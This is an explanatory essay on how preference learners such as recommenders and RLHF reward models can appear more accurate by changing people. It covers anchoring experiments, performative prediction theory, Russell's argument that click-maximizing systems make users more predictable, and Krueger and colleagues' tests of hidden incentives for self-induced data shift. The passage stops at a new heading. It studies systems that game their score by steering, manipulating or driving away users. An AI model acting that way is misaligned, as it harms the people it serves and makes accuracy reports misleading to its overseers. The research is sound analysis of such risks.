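# How systems that learn preferences can create the consistency they measure

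## How learning from choices can change the choices

A preference learner is a system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or comparisons. The most familiar kind is the recommender, which streaming services, shops and social networks use to select the items each person sees, usually to increase clicks, viewing time or purchases. Companies that build chatbots use another kind when they ask people which of two answers is better and train the chatbot on the replies. Engineers judge both kinds by how well they predict or satisfy people's choices. A system can score well because it has learned what people want, or because the people, their answers, or the set of people answering have changed until the choices fit the system. Engineers can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

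### What the systems learn from

A recommender's core is a scoring function s(u, i, c), which estimates the value of recommending item i to user u in context c, such as the time of day or device (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*). The system scores many candidates and shows the highest scorers in descending order. Most platforms have few explicit ratings and rely on purchases, searches and dwell time (how long a person lingers on an item). Economists call preferences inferred from such behavior revealed preferences, and those people report when asked stated preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) notes that industry has largely moved away from systems that use ratings because they predicted behavior less well.

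A recommender predicts how someone will react to an unfamiliar item from the reactions of people with similar histories. Matrix factorization, the basis of many winning entries in the Netflix Prize (a contest in predicting film ratings that began in 2006), gives every user and every item a list of typically 20 to 100 numbers. It multiplies the matching numbers in a user's list and an item's list, then adds the results to get a score. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, the contest shifted much of researchers' effort to accuracy on test data, whereas earlier work had also weighed trust, usefulness and satisfaction.

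Researchers disagree about how to measure a recommender's accuracy. The usual test hides some ratings, has the system predict them, and calculates the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. *Rank-Preference Consistency as the Appropriate Metric for Recommender Systems* (2024) proposes counting the pairs of items that the system ranks in the opposite order from the person's ratings, on the grounds that a recommender mostly needs the order. Both measures compare predictions with recorded choices, and neither accounts for how those choices came about.

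Chatbot training relies on a reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes. Researchers use reward functions to represent what a person wants or to define what an agent should maximize. Stuart Russell (2022) recounts in *If We Succeed* that von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximizing such a number. One condition is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see a prompt with two responses and pick one. A reward model, which is a reward function fitted to these choices, learns to give the picked response the higher number, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses that get high numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the fitting step is ordinary logistic regression on differences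 in reward. The fitted model is a proxy for the raters' imperfect judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, time pressure and ambiguity among the things that shape those judgments, and a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

### Consistency and predictability

Every preference learner needs a preference model: the formula it assumes links what people want to what they choose. A very common one is the logit rule,

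P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_a − u_b))),

where u_a and u_b are the utilities of the two options, numbers for how much the person wants each, and β says how strictly choices follow utilities. At β = 0 the person tosses a coin. At a very high β the person almost always takes the better option. The Bradley–Terry model, which *RENEW* (2026) writes out as the standard formula in RLHF, is this rule with rewards in place of utilities and β fixed at 1.

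Consistency here means that a person's choices contain no cycles, stay the same when a question is repeated, and fit one stable ranking well. Predictability is how often the best available forecast of the person's next choice is right. Suppose someone's utilities for three films are 2, 1 and 0, and each choice is drawn independently using the logit rule.

| | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two adjacent films | 73% | 98% |
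| Picks the best film over the worst | 88% | over 99.9% |
| Gives the same answer twice about adjacent films | 61% | 96% |
| Three pairwise choices form a cycle | 12.7% | under 0.1% |
| Best possible forecast is right, averaged over the three pairs | 78% | 99% |

The cycle figure comes from multiplying the choice probabilities. Choosing the first film over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first has probability 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119, or about 6.4%, and the reverse cycle is equally likely. At β = 4 the person looks coherent and the forecaster looks excellent, but the ranking of the films is the same in both columns. The best forecasting strategy is also the same, which is always to bet on the film with the higher utility.

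Someone who picks the better film with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never higher than p when p is at least one half. So a good forecaster can predict the person's next answer better than their own earlier answer does. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, make the same point about MovieLens, a film-rating site. They found 1,444 cases in which a member had rated one film twice, a median of three years apart. The two ratings were identical 49% of the time and put a member's films in the same order 86% of the time. The recommenders they trained ordered films correctly 64% to 67% of the time. The researchers call the 86% "a reference, not a ceiling", because a forecast of stable taste can match a later rating better than one noisy old rating does.

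Noise in people's ratings still limits how accurately a recommender can predict them. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had people rate the same film trailers several times, and only 35% of them gave constant ratings. The best recommender by RMSE predicts each person's average rating for each item, but even its predictions miss by the amount the ratings scatter. This minimum error is the "magic barrier". If the ratings scatter less, the barrier drops for every recommender, even if none of them has improved. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation*, use the regularity of users' behavior to look for the corresponding limit on short lists of recommendations. Real systems may be far from such limits. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that on some datasets the best algorithms still fell far short of the theoretical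 bound, which leaves plenty of room to improve the algorithms themselves.

Comparisons of chatbot answers are noisy too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. Ignoring ties, if each choice were a flip of a weighted coin, that rate would mean even a perfect forecaster could predict at most about 80% of the choices. The sample is tiny, so 80% is only a rough guide.

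Consistency also doesn't guarantee that the learner is measuring the right thing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement over time from agreement across wordings, orders of presentation and related items. The paper adds that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may pass such checks while answering a different question from the one the designers intended.

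### Five ways for measured consistency to rise

Measured consistency can rise because the model of the person improves, the person's preferences change, the person expresses the same preferences differently, some people drop out of the data, or the system chooses which questions to ask.

Everybody hopes for a better model, one that finds a pattern the old model missed in choices that looked erratic. Chen and colleagues give a clear example. When their matrix-factorization model used members' latest ratings instead of a monthly snapshot, the correlation between its forecasts and the members' later ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.54. The films, the members and the ratings to be forecast were the same in both runs.

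Preferences can also move. A reader with a mild interest in several subjects may, after a year of one subject, care about little else, and researchers call it an induced preference shift when the system serving the reader is the cause. Franklin and colleagues stress that influence runs in both directions between behavior and preference, so that a habit which began as a response to a screen can become a taste. (Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference only when someone asks for it, which makes it harder to say what has shifted.)

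A person's answers can also change while their preferences stay the same. Users may rate a film to match public opinion, which recommender researchers call conformity bias, or they may remember their last answer and repeat it. In the logit rule, the simplest case is a rise in β with the utilities fixed. Choices alone cannot distinguish this from a change in preferences, because the formula depends only on β times the utility difference. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 with β = 4 give the same choice probabilities as utilities of 8, 4 and 0 with β = 1, so the choices do not show whether a person has become more careful or has come to care more. Franklin and colleagues cite a general result by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can learn both an agent's rationality and its preferences from its behavior without normative assumptions. Separating the two explanations requires other evidence, such as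 answers given later and away from the system.

Choices in the data can become more consistent because some people leave, even if nobody's behavior changes. If half of a site's users choose with β = 1 and half with β = 4, they pick the better of two adjacent films 86% of the time on average; when the noisier half leaves, the figure rises to 98%. Such filtering can also change the majority's answer. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the steadier raters also tended to see more harm. Platforms can filter people out unintentionally. Users whom the model predicts badly get less relevant recommendations and engage less, as De Pasquale and colleagues describe, so they leave less data for the next round of training. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar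 and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the gap between the people in the data and everyone else. In its worst case, the sample "deceptively fulfills" the predictions and the wider population defies them.

The choice of questions can also change how consistent people appear. The β = 1 person picks the better film 88% of the time when asked only about the best and worst films, compared with 73% for adjacent films. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had at first called one answer "much better" kept their preference 73.9% of the time, against 58.6% for "slightly better", and the researchers then tested their models only on the clear-cut cases. That is a sensible way to get a clean signal, but the resulting agreement rate applies only to easy comparisons. Some systems choose the questions themselves. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline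 RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, which collects more of them adaptively. A recommender does something similar, since people can click only on what it shows them. Adaptive questioning can also lower measured consistency if the system selects hard cases.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, put part of this into a formula. Let φ be the predictor now in use, θ a new one, and D(θ) the data that people produce once θ is in use. The error of the new predictor after deployment is then

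Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term before the bracket is the error on today's data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracket is the change in error caused by the data shifting, and reducing that is steering. *Performative Power* (2022) observes that a firm with enough influence over its users can "steer the population towards more predictable behavior". Steering here includes changes in users' preferences, in how they express them, and in who the users are. All three can be cases of auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's incoming data that its own outputs cause. A predictor that fits its data well may still be steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a predictor performatively stable when it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. Fresh data then give no reason to doubt it, even if another predictor would do better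 once deployed.

The cases ahead range from film ratings to chatbots. To compare them, we ask which of the five ways was at work in each and whether anyone could have known.

### Russell's argument about clicks

The best-known claim that a recommender would change people for the sake of its score comes from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Social media algorithms, Russell writes in a passage that Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us* quotes at length, typically aim to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. One would expect the solution to be showing people what they like to click on. According to Russell it is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". The argument needs several premises, some of which the passage leaves implicit:

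- The system's objective is clicks, and later clicks count as well as the next one.
- A more predictable user yields more clicks, because the system can supply items that this user will reliably click on.
- What the system shows people can change what they want.
- Some of the preferences within reach are more predictable than the ones people start with. Russell's example is extreme political views; it is hard, the passage remarks, to imagine what die-hard centrists would reliably click on.
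- The algorithm finds such changes in the course of learning to maximize its reward.

More predictable users don't necessarily click more. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing, so the argument has to concern people who become predictably willing to click. Russell's later warning, in the 2022 essay, is that a machine may mold preferences so that they are "easier to satisfy". That is slightly different from making people predictable, since someone who is equally happy with everything is very easy to satisfy but quite hard to predict.

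Whether a recommender plans for later clicks, as the argument requires, depends on how it is built. *An MDP-based Recommender System* (2013) proposed one that would accept a lower immediate reward in exchange for more likely or more profitable rewards later. But De Pasquale and colleagues report that recommenders based on reinforcement learning remain largely experimental and are not yet widely deployed. A myopic system, which optimizes only the immediate reward, might still change its users, but it would not be optimizing for any resulting gain.

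A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubts that existing ones do. It argues that making people more predictable is difficult, and that the benefit would probably be small compared with noise and with the much easier gains from showing people what they already like. It adds that introducing someone to a new video channel can make their next clicks easier to predict by giving them new information, without changing what they want. One reply pointed out that Facebook had at least experimented with deep reinforcement learning for its notifications, a method that suggests some planning ahead.

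Russell has continued to make this argument. The New Statesman (2021) quoted it from the BBC's Reith Lectures, and Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a United States Senate forum that recommenders gradually modify people to turn them into "more predictable consumers of content". Testing whether deployed feeds do this requires field evidence. A rise in predictability would not be enough to show it, because four of the five ways predictability can rise leave people's preferences unchanged.

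## Ratings that move toward the prediction on the screen

Film sites often show people a prediction of how much they will like a film beside the place where they rate it. The rating goes back into the recommender as training data, and engineers compare it with the prediction to measure the system's accuracy. If people shift their ratings toward the prediction, the system learns partly from its own output. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) warn in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* that this can artificially raise the system's measured accuracy.

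Psychologists call this anchoring, where people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. In Tversky and Kahneman's original studies, the number came from a wheel of fortune, and it still moved people's estimates of things like the number of African countries in the United Nations. The error is easy to see in those studies because the questions have right answers. Without a right answer to check a rating against, it is hard to say whether a number on the screen has distorted someone's opinion or helped to form it.

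### Experiments with altered forecasts

In *Is Seeing Believing*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked MovieLens members to re-rate films they had already rated. Some films appeared without a prediction, while others appeared with a "predicted" rating that was actually the member's earlier rating, either unchanged or moved up or down by one star. Members' new ratings shifted in the direction of the alterations. In *Explanations and Interface Variations*, a university lecture on the experiment, Sami (2009) puts the consistency of re-ratings at 60% and says it rose when members saw an accurate prediction. Measured consistency rose because the screen showed members their earlier ratings, so the increase did not require a change in their taste.

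These members had watched the films before the experiment and were rating them from memory, so the prediction may only have filled in what they had forgotten. Adomavicius and colleagues designed three laboratory studies to rule this out by having people rate things they had just seen or read.

In the first study, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars, in half-star steps. A control group saw no forecast and gave the episode 3.22 on average. The others saw an invented forecast of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. The second study, with 197 people, used a working recommender. It picked a show the person hadn't seen, with a forecast between 2.5 and 3.5 stars, and the researchers showed that forecast unchanged, raised or lowered it by 1.5 stars, or hid it. In the third study, 61 people rated 50 jokes and then read 40 more with forecasts attached. The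 researchers had shifted 30 of those forecasts up or down by between half a star and 1.5 stars.

| | Gap between high and low displays | Gap between the resulting ratings | Pull per star of display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom episode, forecast shown first | 3 stars | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Television show chosen by a recommender | 3 stars | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes | 3 stars | 1.06 | 0.35 |

In the first two effects, the groups differed by 0.71 and 0.53 of a standard deviation, which is medium-sized by the usual standard. With jokes, the researchers could also see that ratings moved roughly in proportion to the size of the shift. The correlation between the shift and a person's response averaged 0.37 but ranged widely, from −0.27 to 0.87, so some readers ignored the predictions or went slightly against them.

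In the sitcom study, some people saw the prediction only after the episode had finished, when it could no longer affect how they watched. Their ratings still differed by 0.55 stars between high and low predictions, which was not significantly different from the 0.70 among people who saw the prediction beforehand. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the prediction probably influences people while they are deciding on a rating. This suggests that it changes how people express their preferences, although someone might also revise their opinion of an episode that has just ended.

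The evidence that trust in the recommender matters is weak. When the researchers described the recommender as an early version still under test, the gap between ratings given after high and low predictions fell from 0.70 stars to 0.25, which was no longer statistically significant. The journal version of the work, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences* (2013), describes the effect as sensitive to the system's perceived reliability. But that claim depends on the difference between the two gaps, which is only about 1.3 times its standard error when calculated from the 2011 means and standard deviations, so chance could easily produce it.

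These experiments show much more clearly that displaying forecasts moves ratings than that it makes a recommender look accurate. If everyone moved a fixed fraction of the way toward an unaltered forecast, the gap between forecast and rating would shrink by the same fraction. With the jokes' pull of 0.35, the root mean square error should have dropped from 1.07 without a display to about 0.70 with one, but the published averages and standard deviations imply 0.99. For the television shows, they imply a slightly higher error with a display (0.97) than without one (0.95). One likely reason for the shortfall is that ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to the forecast, and the pull does not reduce that variation. The comparison is also imperfect because the jokes without forecasts came last in the session.

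None of the three studies shows whether the effect lasted, because the researchers collected ratings straight after the viewing or reading and did not ask again later without a prediction on the screen. Cosley and colleagues' re-rating experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted either.

The best-known evidence of a longer-lived effect comes from a shopping experiment by Häubl and Murray (2003), in which the product attributes that a shopping agent asked about mattered more in shoppers' later choices. An agent that asks about a tent's weight but never its durability could teach people to care about weight. The shoppers in the experiment had no displayed rating to copy, so anchoring on a number can't explain the result. Their preferences may have changed, or the questions may have drawn attention to something they already cared about.

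Predictions can also influence people before they watch a film. Chen and colleagues cite a field experiment on MovieLens by Aridor and co-authors, in which recommendations changed what members expected of films they had not seen, and those expectations changed what they watched. The recommender therefore affects which films are rated as well as the ratings they receive.

Much of the follow-up work on anchoring comes from the original team. *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius et al., 2019) again studied the effects of altered forecasts and addressed a possible objection to the method. The studies measure "rating drift", the person's rating minus the system's forecast, and then use the forecast to help explain the drift, so the same number appears on both sides of the equation. Replacing drift with the plain rating left every conclusion the same. Cosley and colleagues had already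 found that ratings follow the displayed forecast, so the basic finding doesn't depend on this team alone. The size of the effect is less certain, as it was roughly twice as large for jokes as for television shows.

### A three-star film with a four-star forecast

Suppose someone would privately give a film 3 stars, the site displays 4, and the person's report moves 40% of the way toward the display. That is slightly more than the average pull for jokes. Leaving out noise,

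report = taste + 0.4 × (display − taste) = 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

The site compares its forecast of 4 with the report of 3.4 and records an error of 0.6, although the true error is 1.0. Suppose the site retrains by taking the latest report as its next forecast, then asks the person to rate the film again. The new rating depends on whether the film has become more appealing to this person or the displayed forecast only affected the answer.

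| | The pull is momentary | Taste itself moves |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | display 4, report 3.4, error 0.6 | display 4, report 3.4, error 0.6 |
| Second rating | display 3.4, report 3.16, error 0.24 | display 3.4, report 3.4, error 0 |
| Third rating | display 3.16, report 3.06, error 0.10 | display 3.4, report 3.4, error 0 |
| Forecast settles at | 3 | 3.4 |
| Starting from a display of 2, it settles at | 3 | 2.6 |

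If the pull is momentary, the system corrects itself, and the error score is misleadingly low only for a while. If taste moves, the forecast and the person's taste both settle at 3.4, and the system makes no further errors. If the system had started by showing a 2, both would have settled at 2.6, and it would have been just as accurate. The final taste also depends on how often the site retrains. If the site left the 4 on the screen for five ratings and taste moved 40% of the remaining distance each time, the person's taste would end up at 3.92.

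The two columns are identical after the first rating, so a site that collects only one rating per film can't distinguish them. A repeat rating helps. Asking later with no prediction on the screen would also help, because the person would answer 3 in one case and 3.4 in the other. But showing that 3.4 was a change also requires a rating from before the prediction was first displayed.

Could the site just subtract the pull? *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* explores an algorithm that adjusts ratings after the fact. In the example above, the adjustment would be

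taste = (report − 0.4 × display) / 0.6,

which turns 3.4 back into 3. It works only if the 40% is right for this person, and dividing by 0.6 also enlarges any random noise in the report by two thirds. If taste has really moved, the formula gives the wrong answer, because it removes a change that the person would now endorse.

Even a brief influence on ratings can be slow to fade when people see each other's ratings. Online shops commonly display the average rating from other customers, and *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, compares the anchoring this causes with the anchoring caused by personal forecasts. Suppose everyone would privately rate a film 3, but someone plants a first rating of 4 on a site that displays the running average. If the next 99 viewers ignore the display, the average falls to 3.01.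 If each instead gives a rating 40% of the way from 3 to the displayed average, the average falls only to 3.07, about seven times as far above 3. Sami's lecture makes this point in general terms, calling such manipulation "(somewhat) self-sustaining".

The timing of ratings can help test whether predictions influence them, without a laboratory experiment. In 2023 and 2024, MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate films they said they had not seen. Chen and colleagues compared those guesses with the members' later ratings and found a correlation of 0.69. Because making a guess might influence the later rating, they also looked at films that members had rated years earlier but then reported as unseen. The guesses could not have influenced these earlier ratings, and their correlation with the guesses was 0.67. This similarity suggests that the guesses mostly predicted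 the later ratings rather than influencing them, though it isn't conclusive because the two groups of films differ. Anyone evaluating a recommender could make a similar check by comparing its predictions with ratings that people entered before seeing the predictions.

### Performative prediction

In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt gave a general theory of forecasts that change the data used to judge them, and called it performative prediction. The theory applies well beyond star ratings. A bank's credit model changes what applicants report about themselves, and a health forecast can change a patient's behavior and therefore their health.

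The theory's two main definitions use the notation from the previous section, with Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the error of θ on the data produced under φ. In these terms, a predictor θ* is performatively stable if

Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*)) for every alternative θ,

and performatively optimal if

Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every alternative θ.

Stability and optimality differ only in the last bracket. Optimality judges each alternative on the data that alternative would have produced, which an engineer can't observe without deploying it. In the star example with a momentary pull, a forecast of 3 is both stable and optimal, but in general stable and optimal forecasts can differ.

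A stable predictor is also one that retraining leaves unchanged: fit a new model to the data it produces, and the same model comes back. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, set out the earlier results on when repeated retraining reaches such a point. Those results rely on three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
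- γ measures how sharply the error curves upward around its minimum. A larger γ pins down the best-fitting model more firmly.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if εβ/γ is less than 1. For squared error on a single number, β and γ are both 2, and in the star example ε is 0.4 because each extra star displayed moves the report by 0.4 stars. The ratio is 0.4, so each retraining multiplies the true error by 0.4, reducing it from 1.0 to 0.4 and then to 0.16. If each extra star displayed moved the report by 1.2 stars, the error would grow with every retraining until the ends of the rating scale limited it.

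Many real systems break the condition because people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo describe public schools in Wisconsin that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. The chance of graduating jumps at that threshold, so a tiny change in the forecast can change the outcome a great deal. In their minimal example, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is at or below one half, and 0 whenever it is above. A model that forecasts 0 is retrained to forecast 1 after the outcome is 1, then retrained to forecast 0 after the outcome is 0. This cycle repeats forever because no single forecast is stable. Even when a stable forecast exists, Anagnostides and co-authors recently showed that finding it can be computationally intractable once the ratio exceeds 1.

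Farina and Perdomo avoid these obstacles by letting the learner choose at random among several models. Their result applies to any "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average error over time comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. If the learner picks uniformly among all the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, and the approximation improves the longer the algorithm runs. The result holds however people respond to forecasts. In the example with no stable forecast, gradient descent moves the forecast a little toward each new outcome, and the forecast eventually hovers around one half. The outcomes then split about evenly between 0 and 1, and no fixed forecast fits them better than one half, even though the forecaster determines every outcome by landing just above or just below that value.

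### Forecasts that pass every test

Economists worried about this problem before recommenders existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still match it on average, but they did not show how to find such a forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a learner can always find one efficiently when forecasts affect outcomes but do not change the information about each person.

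The result covers much more than matching on average. Let x be what the forecaster knows about a person, p the forecast and y the outcome. Perdomo requires that

|E[c(x, p) × (y − p)]| ≤ ε

for every function c in some chosen collection, where E is the average over people and ε is now a small allowance for error. Each c works as a test. One might pick out people over 60 who received a forecast of about 70%, and the condition then says that the forecasts for that group can't be far off on average. For yes-or-no outcomes this is equivalent to saying that no test in the collection can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities.

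To find such a predictor, Perdomo considers a harder problem in which an opponent sees each forecast and then chooses the outcome that makes it most wrong. Existing algorithms keep the average error small even against that opponent. The learner runs one of them on real people, keeps the forecasting rule from every round, and then picks one of those rules at random for each new person. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, as in many ordinary statistical problems.

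Someone inspecting the resulting data might wrongly conclude that the predictor had no influence, or in Perdomo's words that "It's just a great predictor." Perdomo proves that a forecast can pass every such test while explaining none of the variation in outcomes, and that its error can be at least as large as any alternative's would have been.

This can happen in a toy case where viewers trust forecasts completely. If a site gives them a 50% chance of liking a film, they are equally likely to like it or not. A higher forecast makes them like it, and a lower one makes them dislike it. A site that always forecasts 50% is right about the frequency in every group of viewers, so it passes every test. It is also performatively stable, because no other forecast would better fit the data it produces. Yet its average squared error is 0.25, the highest possible in this example, while a site that always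 forecasts 100% would have no error.

A site that always forecasts 0% and makes people dislike everything can be performatively optimal, and so can a site that gives people films they enjoy. Optimality fixes the weakness of stability by giving predictors credit for steering people, but if accuracy is the only goal, where people are steered doesn't affect the score. Perdomo notes that the loss function, the formula for scoring a predictor, can also reward particular outcomes. A designer would then have to say which outcomes are good, because the data can't determine that.

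The standard theory also assumes that people respond only to the predictor now in use. That fits a person whose taste is fixed and whose rating is swayed only by today's display. If earlier displays have changed the person's taste, the response to a display of 3.4 depends on whether an earlier display showed 4 or 2. Researchers call such settings stateful. Earlier work on them assumed that small changes in the model produce only small changes in the data. Farina and Perdomo drop that assumption and extend their guarantee to data that depend on the entire history of deployed models.

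Their guarantee compares the learner's errors with those of the best fixed predictor on the data that this history produced. For the person whose taste moved to 3.4, the site has a squared error of 0.36 on the first rating and none afterwards, while a fixed forecast of 3.4 would have had none throughout. The average shortfall after T ratings is therefore 0.36/T, which approaches zero as T grows. The figure is the same for the person who first saw a 2 and settled at 2.6. Farina and Perdomo reasonably present stability as protection against runaway feedback, since the forecasts stop moving in both cases. But the comparison doesn't use the original taste of 3, so the guarantee can't be used to detect that either person has changed.

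## A simulated news recommender that changes its audience

A film site can change people's ratings without gaining anything from it, but Russell's argument about clicks requires an algorithm that changes people because the changes improve its score. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used small simulations to find out which learning algorithms do this. In the largest simulation, a news site that started with ten types of reader typically ended up with one.

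### Shifts and incentives

Krueger and colleagues coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for changes in the data a learner receives that the learner itself causes. The term doesn't cover a crash predictor that was trained on summer driving and receives different data in winter, because the predictor didn't cause the change.

They distinguish two forms, where x is the user who arrives and y is what that user clicks on. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of people using the service. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. Engineers who drop inconsistent raters from a dataset change the mix directly. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), what a given type of user clicks on. For example, people who have seen a false news story once tend to find it more believable the next time (the illusory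 truth effect), so they may become more interested in similar stories. A concept shift can be a change in taste or only in how people express it.

Krueger and colleagues don't regard such shifts as bad in themselves. A collision-warning system changes its own data when drivers heed its warnings and avoid the crashes it predicted, which is what its designers wanted. The designers of a news recommender want it to predict the interests of the readers it already has, and it doesn't do that if it becomes more accurate by replacing them with more predictable readers. The researchers also don't want a system to resist every change in people's preferences, since people sometimes change their minds because of a good argument. They would often prefer that the system have no incentive to cause or prevent such changes.

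In their terms, an incentive is present if some behavior would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive when it actually behaves that way. Suppose some readers are harder to predict than others. Driving them away would improve the recommender's score, so the incentive is present, but it may stay hidden from a myopic recommender, whose training takes no account of who visits later. Even if the incentive is revealed, the recommender might not pursue it, because working out which articles drive people away could be too hard.

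This makes good behavior hard to interpret. A recommender that leaves its audience alone may have no incentive to change it, or may be unable to. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", a software engineering term for small checks of a single property. The tests are simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### Two small tests

In the supervised-learning test, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, both with an average of 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but if the learner guessed more than 0.5 for y₂ on the previous step, y₁ is exactly 0. The score is squared error.

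The best guess for the current step is 0 for both numbers. Guessing just over 0.5 for y₂ adds 0.25 to the expected error now and removes σ² from the error on the next step, so the incentive is present whenever σ² is more than 0.25. If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses 0 for both numbers has an expected total error of 2 per step, while one that always guesses just over 0.5 for y₂ has an error of 1.25. The second learner predicts y₂ less accurately, and its total error is lower only because its guesses make y₁ easier to predict.

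The learner uses stochastic gradient descent. Its update for y₂ doesn't account for what happens to y₁ afterwards, so on average it pulls the guess back to 0.

The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

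Whatever the agent did last round, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating now but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating is like a recommender giving up a click today for an audience that will click more tomorrow. A myopic agent should defect, so an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test.

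The agent learned by REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. Krueger and colleagues set its discount factor, the weight on future rewards, to zero, so each action got credit only for the reward in the same round. Without additions to these basic algorithms, the learners almost always passed both tests.

### Why copying the best learners reveals the incentive

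Adding population-based training changed the results. This method trains many learners in parallel and compares them at regular intervals. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including everything they have learned, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The individual learners were as myopic as before, and the measure of performance was still loss or reward, taken on the last step of each interval. Yet large populations often failed both tests, and shorter intervals made failure more likely.

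An outer loop of this kind can reward foresight because it compares learners after their earlier actions have had consequences. A learner that cooperated throughout a ten-step interval is already benefiting from its earlier cooperation by the end. But learners also failed when the interval was a single step, which leaves no time for consequences to build up. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation explains these failures. A learner cooperating now probably cooperated last round too, so its latest reward is likely to include the benefit.

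One example begins with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. If the method overwrites the worst learner with a copy of the best after each round, the payoff table determines what happens next. The overwritten learner takes on the best learner's policy but stays in its own game, where its own last move still counts.

| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copying after the round |
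|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 1 replaces 2 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 2 replaces 1 |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 2 |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 2 |

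From round 7 everyone cooperates and scores 0. Defection benefits each learner only once. In round 2 the newest defector has the best score and the previous defector has the worst, so the copy replaces a learner that was already defecting. No learner in this example plans ahead, and the procedure never adds up rewards over time.

To test the two explanations separately, Krueger and colleagues tried an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over each interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if the longer time span alone caused the effect. Population-based training is therefore not the only outer loop that can undo a learner's myopia.

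Their remedy is context swapping. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment after every step, so another learner inherits the consequences of its actions. In the five-learner example, a lone defector would keep entering games where another learner had just cooperated, and would earn 1/2 each time. The cooperator that followed it into a game would get −1 and be replaced next. Defection would spread, which is what the designers want in this test. Swapping returned both tests to near their original results, although with ten learners and one-step intervals the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

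### Q-learning without an outer loop

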